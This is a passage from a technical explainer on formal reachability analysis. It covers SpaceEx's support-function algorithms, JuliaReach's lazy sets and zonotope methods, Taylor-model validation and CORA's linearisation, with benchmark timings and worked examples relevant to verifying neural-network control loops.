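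The requirement being checked should determine the template directions. The template should include the normals of the safety limits, guards and invariants, because the proof depends on those boundaries. In a model of the International Space Station with 270 variables, SpaceEx took 40 seconds for a property of one variable and 45 minutes for a property of all 270. Describing the whole set evenly does not work in high dimensions. Frehse notes in *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time* that the number of directions needed for an error ε in n dimensions grows like 1/εⁿ⁻¹. With ten variables, halving the error takes about 512 times as many directions.

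If the template polyhedron overlaps the dangerous states because of an unlucky choice of directions, the tool can add a direction that separates the two and evaluate only that one. Later versions of the method search for such directions automatically.

### Letting the error set the time step

The ball of radius α is a crude correction because it enlarges the set equally in all directions, although a trajectory may curve in only one of them. The 2011 version of SpaceEx replaced it with a tighter enclosure. For each moment in the step, the algorithm interpolates linearly between X₀ and ΦX₀ and adds an error term derived from both ends of the step. Without inputs, this term is zero at the start and end, where the sets are known exactly, and enlarges the set only in between.

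The new enclosure also gives a separate error bound for each direction, which SpaceEx uses to choose the time step. The user sets an acceptable error, and SpaceEx takes shorter steps where the bound would otherwise exceed it. Each direction can have its own sequence of steps, so a fast-changing variable does not require short steps for a slow one. Each new step length requires a new matrix exponential, which SpaceEx stores for reuse.

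On the helicopter example, the analysis took 200 seconds with the old enclosure, 24 seconds with the new one, and 14 seconds with the new one and variable steps. Frehse and colleagues guarantee an error below 0.025 here, but only for the continuous motion. Frehse later noted that in a hybrid system, LGG's tolerance is not a hard bound on the total error, because it excludes the error added when LGG merges sets at jumps.

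### Adding time as a dimension

LGG produces at least one set per time step, so higher accuracy requires more sets, and every set that reaches a guard can start its own flowpipe. Frehse, Rajat Kateja and Le Guernic addressed this problem in *Flowpipe approximation and clustering in space-time* (2013), the origin of the STC scenario.

For each direction ℓ, STC computes a piecewise linear curve that lies above the support function at all times, by at most ε. A piece with slope a and intercept b gives the constraint ℓ·x ≤ at + b. If time is treated as another variable, this is the linear constraint ℓ·x − at ≤ b. Over any time interval where all the curves are concave, these constraints define a single convex polyhedron that covers the whole interval, regardless of the number of time steps. STC splits the time axis only where some curve is not concave. It can also raise a curve slightly to make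 it concave, as long as the total error stays within the user's limit.

Frehse illustrates this with an object that falls from about 10 m. The flowpipe consists of eight polyhedra with ε = 0.1, but two are enough if a total error of 1 is allowed.

The polyhedra can also fit better than template boxes, because their faces may tilt as time passes. A unit square that slides one unit right and one up sweeps out an area of 3. An upright box around the sweep has an area of 4, while STC with the same four directions gives exactly 3.

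On a filtered version of the switched oscillator, LGG built 6,453 boxes, while STC built 210 polyhedra. With 66 variables, STC was slower, taking 46 seconds to LGG's 27. With 130 variables, it was faster, taking 182 seconds to LGG's 388, because LGG needed more than twice as many rounds before it found no new states.

STC's upper bounds have a known maximum error, so subtracting it gives lower bounds. The set does not reach a safety limit if the upper bound is below it, and does if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the tool reduces ε and recomputes the bounds. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2023) used upper and lower bounds of this kind to build a fully automatic verifier for linear systems, so users don't have to tune the settings by hand.

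### What a network does to the method

SpaceEx can't absorb a network into the matrix A as it does a linear control law, and nearly every step above requires linearity. The matrix exponential solves only linear equations, and the rule that moves a matrix from the set to the direction has no counterpart for a network. A network can also turn a convex set into a non-convex one, and a support function can describe only the convex hull of a non-convex set.

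In this model form, anything nonlinear has to go into the input set U, whether it is a network's output or the approximation error of a nonlinear plant. SpaceEx cannot bound the network's output itself, so another tool has to do this first. The result is sound, but the Minkowski sum combines every state with every input in U, even though a controller's output depends on the state. Combining them this way is right for a real disturbance. In one of Frehse's examples, three automated vehicles follow a human driver who may brake or accelerate freely within a given range, and STC computed their reachable distances in 182 seconds.

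A plant with one variable is enough to show the drawback. The plant x′ = x + u is unstable without control, and the one-neuron network u = −2 tanh x controls it in continuous feedback. The initial states lie between −1 and 1.

| How the network enters the model | Bound on the size of x after 1 s |
|---|---|
| Exact closed loop | 0.50 |
| Linear part plus error: u = −1.64x + e, with e between −0.12 and 0.12 | 0.62 |
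| Independent input: u anywhere between −2 and 2 | 6.2 |

If SpaceEx treats the input as independent, the computed set grows even though the real one shrinks. The approach in the middle row recovers most of the lost precision. SpaceEx can include the term −1.64x in A, so only the remainder e enters as an independent input.

The linear part has to fit the network over the system's whole operating region, and the fit gets worse as that region grows. If x starts between −1.8 and 1.8, a good choice is u = −1.24x + e, where the error e can be as large as ±0.34. All the real trajectories converge to zero, but the computed set can never become narrower than about ±1.4, because the error term could keep the state that far from zero.

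The obvious remedy, fitting a new linear part in each control period when the set is smaller, makes the method less efficient. The recurrence needs little computation because Φ is the same in each step, so the vector rᵢ from one step serves as the starting point for the next. If the matrix changes every time, the tool must carry each direction back through all the earlier matrices again. A run of 1,000 steps then takes about 500,000 matrix-vector products per direction instead of 1,000. Althoff and Frehse confirm that existing support-function algorithms do not scale when the dynamics change. The tool could instead enclose the set in a template polyhedron at the end of each period and restart from there, but this brings back the wrapping effect.

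A controller that samples the state also adds a jump in every control period, and SpaceEx loses accuracy at jumps. The closest case Frehse measured is a four-variable power converter that has no neural network and switches every 25 microseconds. On this model, STC completed 1,000 successor computations in about 900 seconds, while LGG's error grew out of control within the first 50.

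## Delaying set computations and swapping algorithms: how JuliaReach works

JuliaReach can run the same support-function algorithm as SpaceEx. But its developers wrote the set operations as a separate library, so other algorithms, including the code that handles neural networks, can use them too.

### The packages

A neural control loop involves four JuliaReach packages:

| Package | Task |
|---|---|
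| LazySets.jl | Stores sets and computes with them |
| ReachabilityAnalysis.jl | Computes flowpipes for the plant, with or without jumps |
| NeuralNetworkReachability.jl | Passes sets through a network, forwards or backwards |
| ClosedLoopReachability.jl | Runs the control loop by calling the plant and network packages |

For nonlinear plants, the suite also relies on three packages for Taylor models, which have their own repositories outside JuliaReach.

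JuliaReach began with two packages, LazySets and Reachability. ReachabilityAnalysis.jl has since replaced the second. In *JuliaReach*, Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2019) argued that flowpipe tools need much the same machinery but rarely share code. They chose Julia because it compiles code just before running it, so researchers can experiment interactively, as in Python, without later rewriting the slow parts in C++. With LazySets, they wrote a complete reachability algorithm for linear systems in 27 lines. They then added a simple loop for jumps and analysed a system with two modes over 4,000 time steps in a quarter of a second.

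### Storing an operation instead of its result

Set operations in LazySets.jl can be concrete or lazy. A concrete operation computes the new set immediately. A lazy operation only records what to compute, and the library delays the computation until the program queries the result.

Let P be the square with corners (±1, ±1) and Q the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The program needs the sum of AP and BQ, where A maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and B maps it to (2x₁, x₂). In Julia, the user writes

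`S = A*P ⊕ B*Q`

This line computes no shape. It builds a small tree with the sum at the top, the two maps below it and the sets P and Q at the bottom. If the program then asks how far S extends in the direction ℓ = (1, 0), the library works down the tree using the rules for support functions:

ρ_S(ℓ) = ρ_P(Aᵀℓ) + ρ_Q(Bᵀℓ) = ρ_P(1, 1) + ρ_Q(2, 0) = 2 + 2 = 4.

The largest x₁ in S is therefore 4. The exact outline of S combines straight edges with curved arcs, and the library has no basic set type for such a shape. Forets and Schilling (2021) point out in *LazySets.jl* that even the concrete sum of a square and a disc gives an error. The lazy sum works for any direction, and a user who needs a polygon can have the library compute one that encloses S.

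Forets and Schilling timed one query on a lazy set of the kind that covers the first time step. It took 117 nanoseconds, compared with 23.7 microseconds when they first converted the set to a polygon. Each query on the lazy set traverses the whole tree again, so in this example converting first is faster if the program queries more than about 200 directions.

In high dimensions, conversion may be impossible. A box with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, which is too many to list. But JuliaReach's *A Tour of LazySets* reports that finding how far the box's image under a 100 × 100 matrix extends in one direction takes about 7.5 microseconds. Bogomolov and colleagues built a lazy set with 1,000 variables and projected it onto two of them. Computing a bounding box of the projection took 55 milliseconds, and computing a polygon with an error of at most 0.001 took 2 seconds.

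Intersection is the main exception, and the library has to search for a good bound or fall back on a coarse one.

### Choosing the code by argument type

Julia uses multiple dispatch, which means it chooses which version of a function to run based on the types of all its arguments. For example, `linear_map(M, X)`, which computes the concrete linear map, multiplies each corner by M if X is a polygon stored by its corners, or the centre and line segments if X is a zonotope. An algorithm can therefore call `linear_map` in both cases without checking the type of set.

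Specialised methods can be much faster than general ones. When Forets and Schilling intersected a box with a half-space, the general code took 419 microseconds. When the half-space's type recorded that its boundary was parallel to the axes, Julia selected a specialised method that took 0.38 microseconds.

To add a new set type, a developer must supply its dimension and, for lazy operations, a function that returns the set's farthest point in a given direction. The library derives the support function from that point, but for sets that may be unbounded, the developer must also write the support function, according to JuliaReach's *General sets (LazySet)*. The new type then works inside lazy expressions such as `A*P ⊕ B*Q`. If it is a special kind of zonotope, the developer can declare it as one to get the library's general zonotope functions.

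Algorithms are just as easy to exchange, because the user describes the system once and passes the algorithm as an argument to `solve`. Adding HLBS25, a recent algorithm for systems with uncertain parameters, required a new type for uncertain matrices and a new way to cover the first time step, as well as the solver itself. In *My GSoC 2025 Project with JuliaReach* (2025), Alessandro Carraro applies HLBS25 to a two-variable system where one matrix entry lies between −1.1 and −0.9. The model definition uses the same notation as for any other linear system, and only the matrix and the algorithm name are new.

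### Five algorithms for linear plants

JuliaReach's developers used five linear algorithms in the 2026 competition. They name each after its inventors' initials and the year of publication.

| Algorithm | What it stores for each time step | When it pays off |
|---|---|---|
| LGG09 | One number per direction | Large systems with requirements on a few variables |
| GLGM06 | A zonotope | Smaller systems where later steps need the whole set |
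| BFFPSV18 | One low-dimensional set per block of variables | Large, sparse systems with weakly linked blocks |
| ASB07 | A zonotope | Uncertain parameters with narrow ranges |
| HLBS25 | A polynomial zonotope | Uncertain parameters that make the reachable set non-convex |

Each algorithm first turns the differential equation into a rule for moving from one time step to the next. The user can choose the method for this conversion separately from the algorithm, and JuliaReach's *Discretization* describes ten options. `Forward` is the tighter enclosure from the 2011 version of SpaceEx. `NoBloating` adds no margin for the motion between steps, so its result holds only at the ends of the steps. Tool developers call this discrete-time analysis.

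LGG09, the algorithm from SpaceEx, stores bounds on the reachable set in a matrix with one row per direction and one column per time step. The size of this matrix does not depend on the number of variables. JuliaReach has a shortcut for directions that are eigenvectors of Φᵀ, where Φ is the matrix that advances the state by one step. If such a direction d has a positive eigenvalue λ, then Φᵀd = λd, so multiplying by Φᵀ only rescales d. Without inputs, the bound in direction d after k steps is λᵏ times the first one, and JuliaReach needs no further matrix products.

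### Zonotopes and order reduction

GLGM06 stores a complete set at each step. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p, its generators:

Z = { c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξ_p g_p : every ξᵢ lies between −1 and 1 }.

To apply a matrix, the tool multiplies the centre and each generator by it. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of generators. Both operations are exact, so the box from the background section keeps its shape and size as it rotates.

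The lists of generators get longer, though. If a disturbance box acts on a system with two variables, each step adds two generators, so a zonotope that starts with two has 2,002 after 1,000 steps. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by the number of variables, here 1,001. JuliaReach limits the order to 5 by default and replaces the least important generators with a box whenever a set exceeds the limit.

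The default method, which Antoine Girard published in 2005, ranks generators by the sum of their entries' absolute values minus the largest of those values. This difference is small for generators that are short or nearly parallel to an axis, which a box can enclose with little waste. Suppose the limit is order 2, or four generators in two dimensions, and the zonotope has five: (1, 1), (1, −0.5), (0.3, 0.1), (0.1, −0.1) and (0, 0.2). The differences are 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The method keeps (1, 1) and (1, −0.5) and encloses the other three in a box with half-widths 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. The new generators are (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4).

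The reduced set extends as far along each axis as the old one, but its support value in the direction (1, 1) rises from 3.1 to 3.3. This excess brings back the wrapping effect in a milder form.

The right zonotope order depends on the problem. In the 2026 competition, Althoff, Carraro and colleagues used order 1, meaning plain boxes, for JuliaReach's analysis of a car brake and order 800 for one of CORA's analyses of a vehicle platoon. Zonotopes are also convenient for control loops with neural networks, since JuliaReach's network analysis uses them.

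### Splitting the variables into blocks

BFFPSV18 divides the variables into small blocks, for example of one or two variables, and stores a separate set Xᵢ for each block. Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2018), in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices*, combine these small sets with the full matrix Φ. Without inputs, the set for block i after k steps is

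(Φᵏ)ᵢ₁X₁ ⊕ (Φᵏ)ᵢ₂X₂ ⊕ … ⊕ (Φᵏ)ᵢ_b X_b,

where b is the number of blocks and (Φᵏ)ᵢⱼ is the part of Φᵏ through which block j influences block i. The tool can skip every part that is zero, and it only computes the blocks that the requirement mentions. Each set comes directly from the initial blocks, so the error from splitting the variables does not build up from step to step.

The method loses the dependencies between variables in different blocks. For example, if the rotating system starts on the line segment x₂ = −x₁ with x₁ between −0.1 and 0.1, the exact half-width of the reachable set along x₁ at time 0.5 is 0.040. With one variable per block, the algorithm starts from the whole square around the segment and computes a half-width of 0.136.

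According to Forets and Schilling, this was the first approach to verify a control benchmark with 10,000 variables. In 2019, Bogomolov and colleagues compared it with SpaceEx on an oscillator with a chain of filters, limiting the analysis to four jumps. With 64 filter variables, SpaceEx took 7 seconds and JuliaReach 20. With 256, SpaceEx took 1,011 seconds and JuliaReach 212.

JuliaReach's *Decomposition-based method (BFFPSV18)* explains that the algorithm can check the requirement inside the same loop and stop at the first step where a bound fails. In 2026 the developers used BFFPSV18 only on small hybrid models, with all variables in one block, so the competition results do not show how well the decomposition works now.

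### Uncertain parameters

ASB07 and HLBS25 handle plants whose matrix A is not known exactly, for example because the mass of a car depends on its load. ASB07 represents each entry of A by an interval. To multiply a zonotope by an uncertain matrix, the algorithm uses the matrix of interval midpoints and adds a box that covers all deviations from it. The box does not preserve the link between each parameter value and the states it led to.

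HLBS25 keeps part of this record. It writes the matrix as a matrix zonotope, which is a central matrix plus fixed matrices, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. If the state is (ξ, 0) and the matrix maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, βx₁ + x₂), with ξ and β between −1 and 1, the results are the points (ξ, βξ). They form a bow tie of area 2, made of two triangles that meet at the origin. The smallest convex set containing it is a square of area 4. A polynomial zonotope can describe the bow tie exactly because it can store the product βξ.

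Huang, Luo and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) and obtained tighter sets than other methods on two benchmarks, including a vehicle platoon with nine variables. In 2026, JuliaReach used it for a platoon of three vehicles that can lose contact at any time. The developers combined the two modes, with and without communication, into one continuous system whose matrix is uncertain. JuliaReach took 22 seconds to prove a loose limit on the distance between vehicles and 180 seconds to prove a tighter one, while CORA took 8 and 25 seconds. The tighter limit required a zonotope order of 116, twice the order used for the loose one.

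### Krylov methods and the heat benchmark

In Heat3D, the competition's heated-block benchmark, one corner region starts out hot, and the tool has to bound the highest temperature that the centre reaches within 40 time units. The model has one variable for each point of a three-dimensional grid, so refining the grid quickly makes the system very large. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues report these times in seconds, with a dash where a tool has no result:

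| Variables | CORA, continuous time | JuliaReach, continuous time | JuliaReach, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.04 | 2.60 | 0.66 |
| 8,000 | 21.8 | — | 95.6 |
| 125,000 | 1,193 | — | 3,180 |
| 1,000,000 | — | — | — |

JuliaReach is slightly faster on the two smallest models, but only CORA solves the next two in continuous time. CORA is even faster on those two than JuliaReach's discrete-time analysis, which proves less because it covers only the end of each time step.

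The matrix exponential e^(Aδ) limits the size of the model. A is sparse, because each grid point exchanges heat only with its neighbours, but e^(Aδ) is generally dense, and storing it for 125,000 variables would take 125 gigabytes. However, LGG09 needs only the product of the transpose of e^(Aδ) with a direction, and a Krylov method can approximate that product without forming the full matrix.

For a matrix A and a vector v, the method computes v, Av, A²v and so on up to Aᵐ⁻¹v. It then builds perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space and makes them the columns of a matrix V. The small matrix H = VᵀAV describes how A acts within this space, and the approximation is

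e^(Aδ)v ≈ ‖v‖ V e^(Hδ)e₁,

where e₁ is the vector (1, 0, …, 0). The only operations on the large matrix are products with vectors, which are cheap when A is sparse. For the model with 125,000 variables, JuliaReach used m = 131 and so had to compute the exponential of only a 131 × 131 matrix. The developers recommend this approach above roughly 2,000 variables.

JuliaReach's Krylov function for LGG09 computes an approximation, with a default error tolerance of 10⁻⁷. The published formula does not add this error to the bound, but a strict proof would have to include it.

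CORA also uses a Krylov method for the two largest models it solves, and the algorithm chooses its own settings. For the smaller ones, it uses the automatic verifier by Wetzlinger and colleagues. JuliaReach's developers set the step sizes by hand, and the reported times do not include that work.

### The clamped beam

The second large benchmark is a beam that is fixed at one end and pulled at the other. The tool must prove that a point 70% of the way along the beam moves at less than 76 units of speed during the first 0.01 seconds. The beam has very little damping, so it keeps vibrating. The load lies within 1% of 10,000 units and is either constant or free to vary over time. The times are again in seconds:

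| Variables | Load | CORA, continuous time | JuliaReach, continuous time | JuliaReach, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Constant | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 200 | Varying | 0.40 | 1.99 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | Constant | 3.68 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | Varying | 5.38 | 70.0 | 1.94 |
| 2,000 | Constant | 37.27 | 3.74 | 2.20 |
| 2,000 | Varying | 67.79 | 869 | 6.53 |

In continuous time, JuliaReach loses its lead over CORA when the load varies, mainly because it then needs much shorter steps. For the largest model, it needed about 11,000 steps with a constant load and 10 million with a varying one. A constant load can be modeled as an extra variable whose derivative is zero, so the model has no input. With a varying load, the algorithm adds an error bound for the input in every step, and these errors accumulate unless the steps are very short. The discrete-time analysis avoids this work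 and finishes in 6.5 seconds, but it doesn't cover the beam's speed between the steps.

### What carries over to neural networks

The separate set library, LazySets, is the part of this design that helps most with neural networks. NeuralNetworkReachability.jl uses its zonotopes instead of implementing its own, and other groups' network verifiers, such as OVERTVerify.jl, have also used the library. LazySets also has an operation for ReLU, which replaces every negative coordinate of the points in a set with zero.

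The code also accepts different kinds of numbers. One user wanted the derivative of the area where two sets overlap, and adding one line of code made this work with a standard Julia package for automatic differentiation. Developers could use such derivatives to train a controller that is easier to verify, though they would have to check that each set operation involved supports differentiation.

In 2021, Forets and Schilling described proper support for non-convex sets as their next milestone, because the library's common type covered only convex sets. In the current version, that type also includes polynomial zonotopes and unions. Lazy evaluation still works best for convex sets, because it relies on support functions.

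The division into packages also creates maintenance work. A closed-loop analysis depends on the four JuliaReach packages and the three for Taylor models, and a change in any of them can break the others. Some functions need optional packages and stop with an error if the user hasn't loaded them. Multiple dispatch can hide performance problems. If nobody has written a fast method for a pair of set types, Julia may run a general one that gives a correct result but takes hundreds of times longer.

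A new version of Julia can also change JuliaReach's speed, even if JuliaReach's own code stays the same. Recent versions of the Julia compiler introduced a new array implementation that considerably slowed the existing Taylor-model code. Partly for this reason, the developers refactored the Taylor-model libraries for the 2026 competition, and Sasaki and colleagues report notable speedups on some of the neural benchmarks. A project that builds on JuliaReach should therefore pin the versions of Julia and all packages, and repeat its timing tests before upgrading.

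## Bounding nonlinear motion: Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

Most benchmark plants with neural-network controllers are nonlinear. A pendulum's equations contain the sine of its angle, and a quadrotor's equations contain products of velocities with sines and cosines. No fixed matrix Φ advances the reachable set of such a plant, so the linear algorithms do not apply directly.

*Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* distinguishes two main approaches. A tool can approximate the solution of the differential equation by a polynomial, as JuliaReach, Flow* and Ariadne do, or it can replace the equation with a simpler one and solve that, as CORA does. Both approaches need a rigorous bound on the error.

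### A polynomial with an error interval

Let φ(x₀, t) be the solution that starts at x₀. A Taylor model of this solution over a step of length h consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that

φ(x₀, t) − p(x₀, t) ∈ I for every x₀ in the starting set and every t from 0 to h.

For the plant x′ = −x² with x₀ between 0.9 and 1.1, the exact solution is x₀/(1 + x₀t), so the state at time h = 0.1 lies in [0.826, 0.991]. The set narrows because higher trajectories fall faster.

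An Euler step in interval arithmetic does not capture this. It computes x₀ − 0.1x₀² with x₀² anywhere in [0.81, 1.21] and gets [0.779, 1.019], even without an error term. The lower end combines a start at 0.9 with the speed of a trajectory that starts at 1.1. After ten such steps the result is [0.080, 0.809], while the exact interval is [0.474, 0.524].

The second-order Taylor polynomial is p = x₀ − x₀²t + x₀³t². With x₀ = 1 + 0.1z, where z lies between −1 and 1, its value at time 0.1 is

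0.91 + 0.083z − 0.0007z² + 0.00001z³,

which ranges over [0.826, 0.992]. The polynomial does better because every term refers to the same z. The coefficient 0.083 is 0.1 − 0.02 + 0.003, so the faster fall of the higher trajectories cancels part of the initial spread before the tool computes any range. The extra order alone would not help. Inserting the interval [0.9, 1.1] separately into each term of p gives [0.786, 1.032], about as wide as the Euler result.

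### One validated step

The polynomial is not yet a safe bound. To four decimals its lower end is 0.8263, while the true set reaches down to 0.8257. The tool finds a valid error interval with the Picard operator, which takes a candidate trajectory f, inserts it into the differential equation and integrates:

(Pf)(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ f(s)² ds.

The true solution is the only function that P leaves unchanged. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, state the theorem behind the method: if P maps every function within I of p to a function that is also within I of p, then the true solution is within I of p. The tool can therefore guess I and test the guess. For the example, the steps are:

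1. **Polynomial solution.** The tool computes p without any guarantee.
2. **Candidate error interval.** The first term missing from p is −x⁴t³, whose size is below 0.0015 during the step. A reasonable first guess is I = [−0.0015, 0].
3. **Picard iteration.** The tool applies P to p + e, where e can be any error in I. Integrating the square of p produces terms beyond second order, which lie between −0.0014 and 0. The terms 2pe and e² add up to 0.0003 at the upper end. The new error interval is about [−0.0014, 0.0003].
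4. **Contraction test.** The new interval must lie inside the candidate. It does not, because 0.0003 is above 0.
5. **Enlargement.** The tool tries I = [−0.002, 0.001]. The Picard iteration now gives [−0.00161, 0.00044], which lies inside, so the step is valid and the tool can keep the narrower interval.

| Method | Range at time 0.1 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | [0.8257, 0.9910] | 0.165 |
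| Interval Euler step, no error term | [0.7790, 1.0190] | 0.240 |
| Second-order polynomial, no error term | [0.8263, 0.9923] | 0.166 |
| Taylor model with validated error interval | [0.8246, 0.9928] | 0.168 |

Enlarging the candidate can fail if the time step h is too long. Here each Picard iteration multiplies the incoming error by up to 2 × 1.1 × h, which is 0.22 for h = 0.1. For h = 0.5 the factor is 1.1, so with these bounds the result never fits inside the candidate, and the tool has to shorten the step.

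JuliaReach's Taylor-model solvers, TMJets21a and TMJets21b, follow this scheme. Geretti and colleagues explain that the solver gets its first candidate from a second integration, which uses intervals as coefficients. If the contraction test fails, it enlarges the error interval or shortens the step.

### The settings of TMJets

Three parameters matter most, and JuliaReach's documentation gives their defaults:

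- `orderT` (default 8) is the degree of the polynomial in time.
- `orderQ` (default 2) is its degree in the deviation from the centre of the starting set, which is z in the example. With `orderQ` = 1, the term −0.0007z² would move into the error interval.
- `abstol` (default 10⁻¹⁰) controls the step length. The solver chooses the step so that the last terms of the time series are no larger than this value.

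JuliaReach's introductory example shows how `abstol` sets the step size. The example solves x′ = −x sin t, with x₀ between −1 and 1 and `abstol` set to 10⁻¹⁰. The t⁸ coefficient in the solution's Taylor series is 0.0094, and solving 0.0094h⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives h = 0.1008, the length of the solver's first step. At time 15 the error interval is ±4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so `abstol` does not bound the total error. An ordinary Runge–Kutta solver that starts from the same interval diverges, although the true state never leaves [−1, 1].

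By default, the solver lowers `abstol` whenever it cannot validate a step. Dividing the tolerance by 100 shortens the step by a factor of only about 1.8 with `orderT` = 8, compared with 4.6 with `orderT` = 3. Users may also need to raise `maxsteps`, which stops the solver after 2,000 steps by default.

Increasing `orderQ` quickly adds terms. A polynomial of degree Q in n variables has up to (n + Q)!/(n! Q!) coefficients. For a 12-variable quadrotor, the maximum is 13 for degree 1, 91 for degree 2 and 1,820 for degree 4. The tool stores such a polynomial for every variable and every power of time. Ariadne limits the growth by moving terms with small coefficients into the error bound, as Collins, Geretti and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne*.

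### Carrying the error through many steps

The error interval is a box, and each new step starts from the polynomial part plus this box, so the wrapping effect can return.

Tools have several remedies. JuliaIntervals' *TaylorModels.jl*, the package behind TMJets, includes shrink wrapping, which slightly enlarges the polynomial part until it covers the error box. Flow* can keep the error intervals of many earlier steps as separate symbols instead of enclosing them in a new box at every step. Immler, Althoff and colleagues (2018) report that its developers kept them for up to 100 steps in the 2018 competition. Flow* and Ariadne also use preconditioning, which splits the model into a change of coordinates and the motion in the new coordinates.

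A Taylor series also converges only over a limited range, which no error handling can extend. In the example, the series x₀ − x₀²t + x₀³t² − … converges only while x₀t is below 1. If x₀ = 1.1, raising the order therefore cannot make the series accurate for steps longer than 0.91, even though the solution is smooth at all later times.

Wide sets cause the same problem. Xie and Alanwar approximate 1/(1 + 25x²) over [−1, 1] with polynomials of degree 10. The Taylor enclosure is 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial, which they fit to the whole interval rather than to its centre, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide. If the system's update rule is a polynomial, the two methods return identical sets.

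### CORA's alternative: linearise and bound the error

CORA's conservative linearisation replaces the plant in each step with a linear one plus an uncertain error. Wetzlinger and colleagues expand the equation around a point about halfway along the expected motion. For the example, the set's centre is 1 and its speed there is −1, so the expansion point is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and the equation becomes

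x′ = 0.9025 − 1.9x + e, with e = −(x − 0.95)².

The error e depends on the states the plant visits during the step, but those states depend on e. CORA handles this in much the same way as TMJets. It starts with a trial error set, computes the reachable set of the linear system with that error, and bounds the actual error over that reachable set. If the bound does not fit inside the trial set, CORA enlarges the trial set and tries again.

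Here x stays between 0.82 and 1.1, so e lies in [−0.0225, 0]. The linear system then gives [0.8244, 0.9919] at time 0.1, which is about as tight as the Taylor model's bound.

Linearisation lets the tool reuse fast zonotope algorithms for linear systems, but the error grows roughly with the square of the set's width. Making the set five times as wide, so that x₀ ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, raises the bound on the size of e from 0.0225 to at least 0.30.

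For wider sets, CORA can keep the quadratic terms as functions of the state, a method called conservative polynomialisation. Zonotopes cannot represent the result, because a quadratic function can turn a flat-sided set into a curved one.

### Polynomial zonotopes

Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, define a set that can bend in this way. Its points have the form

m₁(α)g₁ + … + m_h(α)g_h + β₁r₁ + … + β_q r_q,

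where all factors α and β lie between −1 and 1. The vectors gᵢ and rⱼ are generators, and each mᵢ is a product of powers of the α factors, such as α₁³α₂. One α can appear in several terms and so link them, while each β appears in only one. With g₁ = (1, 0), m₁ = α, g₂ = (0, 1) and m₂ = α², for example, the set is the parabolic arc of points (α, α²). The smallest convex set around this arc has an area of 4/3, although the arc itself has none.

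The set described by any Taylor model converts exactly into this form. The polynomial supplies the terms in α, and the error interval supplies the terms in β. The validated set from the example becomes approximately

0.9094 + 0.083α − 0.0007α² + 0.00001α³ + 0.0010β.

The library also gives each α factor an identification number to track which sets depend on the same unknown. This matters when a network's output depends on the plant's state.

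Kochdumper and Althoff call the format sparse because it stores only the terms that occur. An earlier format reserved space for every possible term up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that meant 30,045,015 generators, even for a set that the sparse format describes with one. Nonlinear operations still add terms. A quadratic map multiplies every pair of dependent generators, so 20 of them can become 210. The tool then has to simplify the set, which loses some of the links between terms.

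| | Taylor models in TMJets | Linearisation with zonotopes | Polynomialisation with polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex sets at a fixed time | Yes, if `orderQ` is at least 2 | No | Yes |
| Main cost | Polynomial arithmetic and validation | Linear reachability and error bounds | Quadratic or higher-order maps of sets |
| What grows | Coefficients, with the number of variables and `orderQ` | Generators, with each step | Generators, with each multiplication |
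| How the tool limits it | Moves higher-order terms into the error interval | Order reduction | Order reduction |

### Results on continuous plants in 2026

Geretti and colleagues report the following times in seconds. A dash means that the tool has no result.

| Plant | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic scenario | — | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Coupled oscillators | — | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
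| Laub–Loomis, starting set ±0.01 | 24 | 9.3 | 12 | 1.1 |
| Laub–Loomis, starting set ±0.1 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Robertson, β = 10², γ = 10³ | 111 | 151 | 831 | 25 |
| Robertson, β = 10³, γ = 10⁵ | 450 | 239 | 5,589 | 92 |
| Robertson, β = 10³, γ = 10⁷ | 594 | 310 | 6,432 | 217 |

For the Laub–Loomis model, a seven-variable enzyme network, a wider starting set can require much more computation. CORA verified the ±0.01 version with linearisation but needed polynomialisation for the ±0.1 version, which took 27 times as long. DynIbex split the larger set into 64 parts. JuliaReach's time hardly changed, and its final range for the variable of interest was 0.031 wide, compared with 0.060 for CORA.

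For the coupled oscillators, CORA's developers divided the starting set into 13 parts and added two artificial guards by hand to keep the computed set from growing uncontrollably, while JuliaReach needed no splitting.

JuliaReach's developers set `orderQ` to 1 on all these plants, so JuliaReach's sets were convex at any fixed time. Its advantage here therefore did not come from representing curved sets.

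The Robertson reaction tests something else, because it starts from a single state:

x′ = −0.4x + βyz, y′ = 0.4x − βyz − γy², z′ = γy².

The system is stiff, meaning some changes happen thousands of times faster than others. In the last setting, y quickly settles near 0.0002, and small deviations then shrink at a rate of about 4,000 per unit of time. A Picard iteration multiplies errors by roughly this rate times the step length, so steps much longer than 0.00025 tend to fail the contraction test. JuliaReach took 320,181 steps to reach time 40, while CORA took 25,960.

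The three right-hand sides add up to zero, so x + y + z always equals 1. The tools had to enclose this sum at time 40 in an interval narrower than 10⁻⁵. In the last setting, JuliaReach's interval was 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ wide and CORA's was 8.3 × 10⁻⁶. JuliaReach's developers changed the tolerance during the run to get this result, while CORA tuned all but one parameter automatically. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proved that the sum is exactly 1 for all three settings in 0.2 seconds.

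### A check on the error intervals

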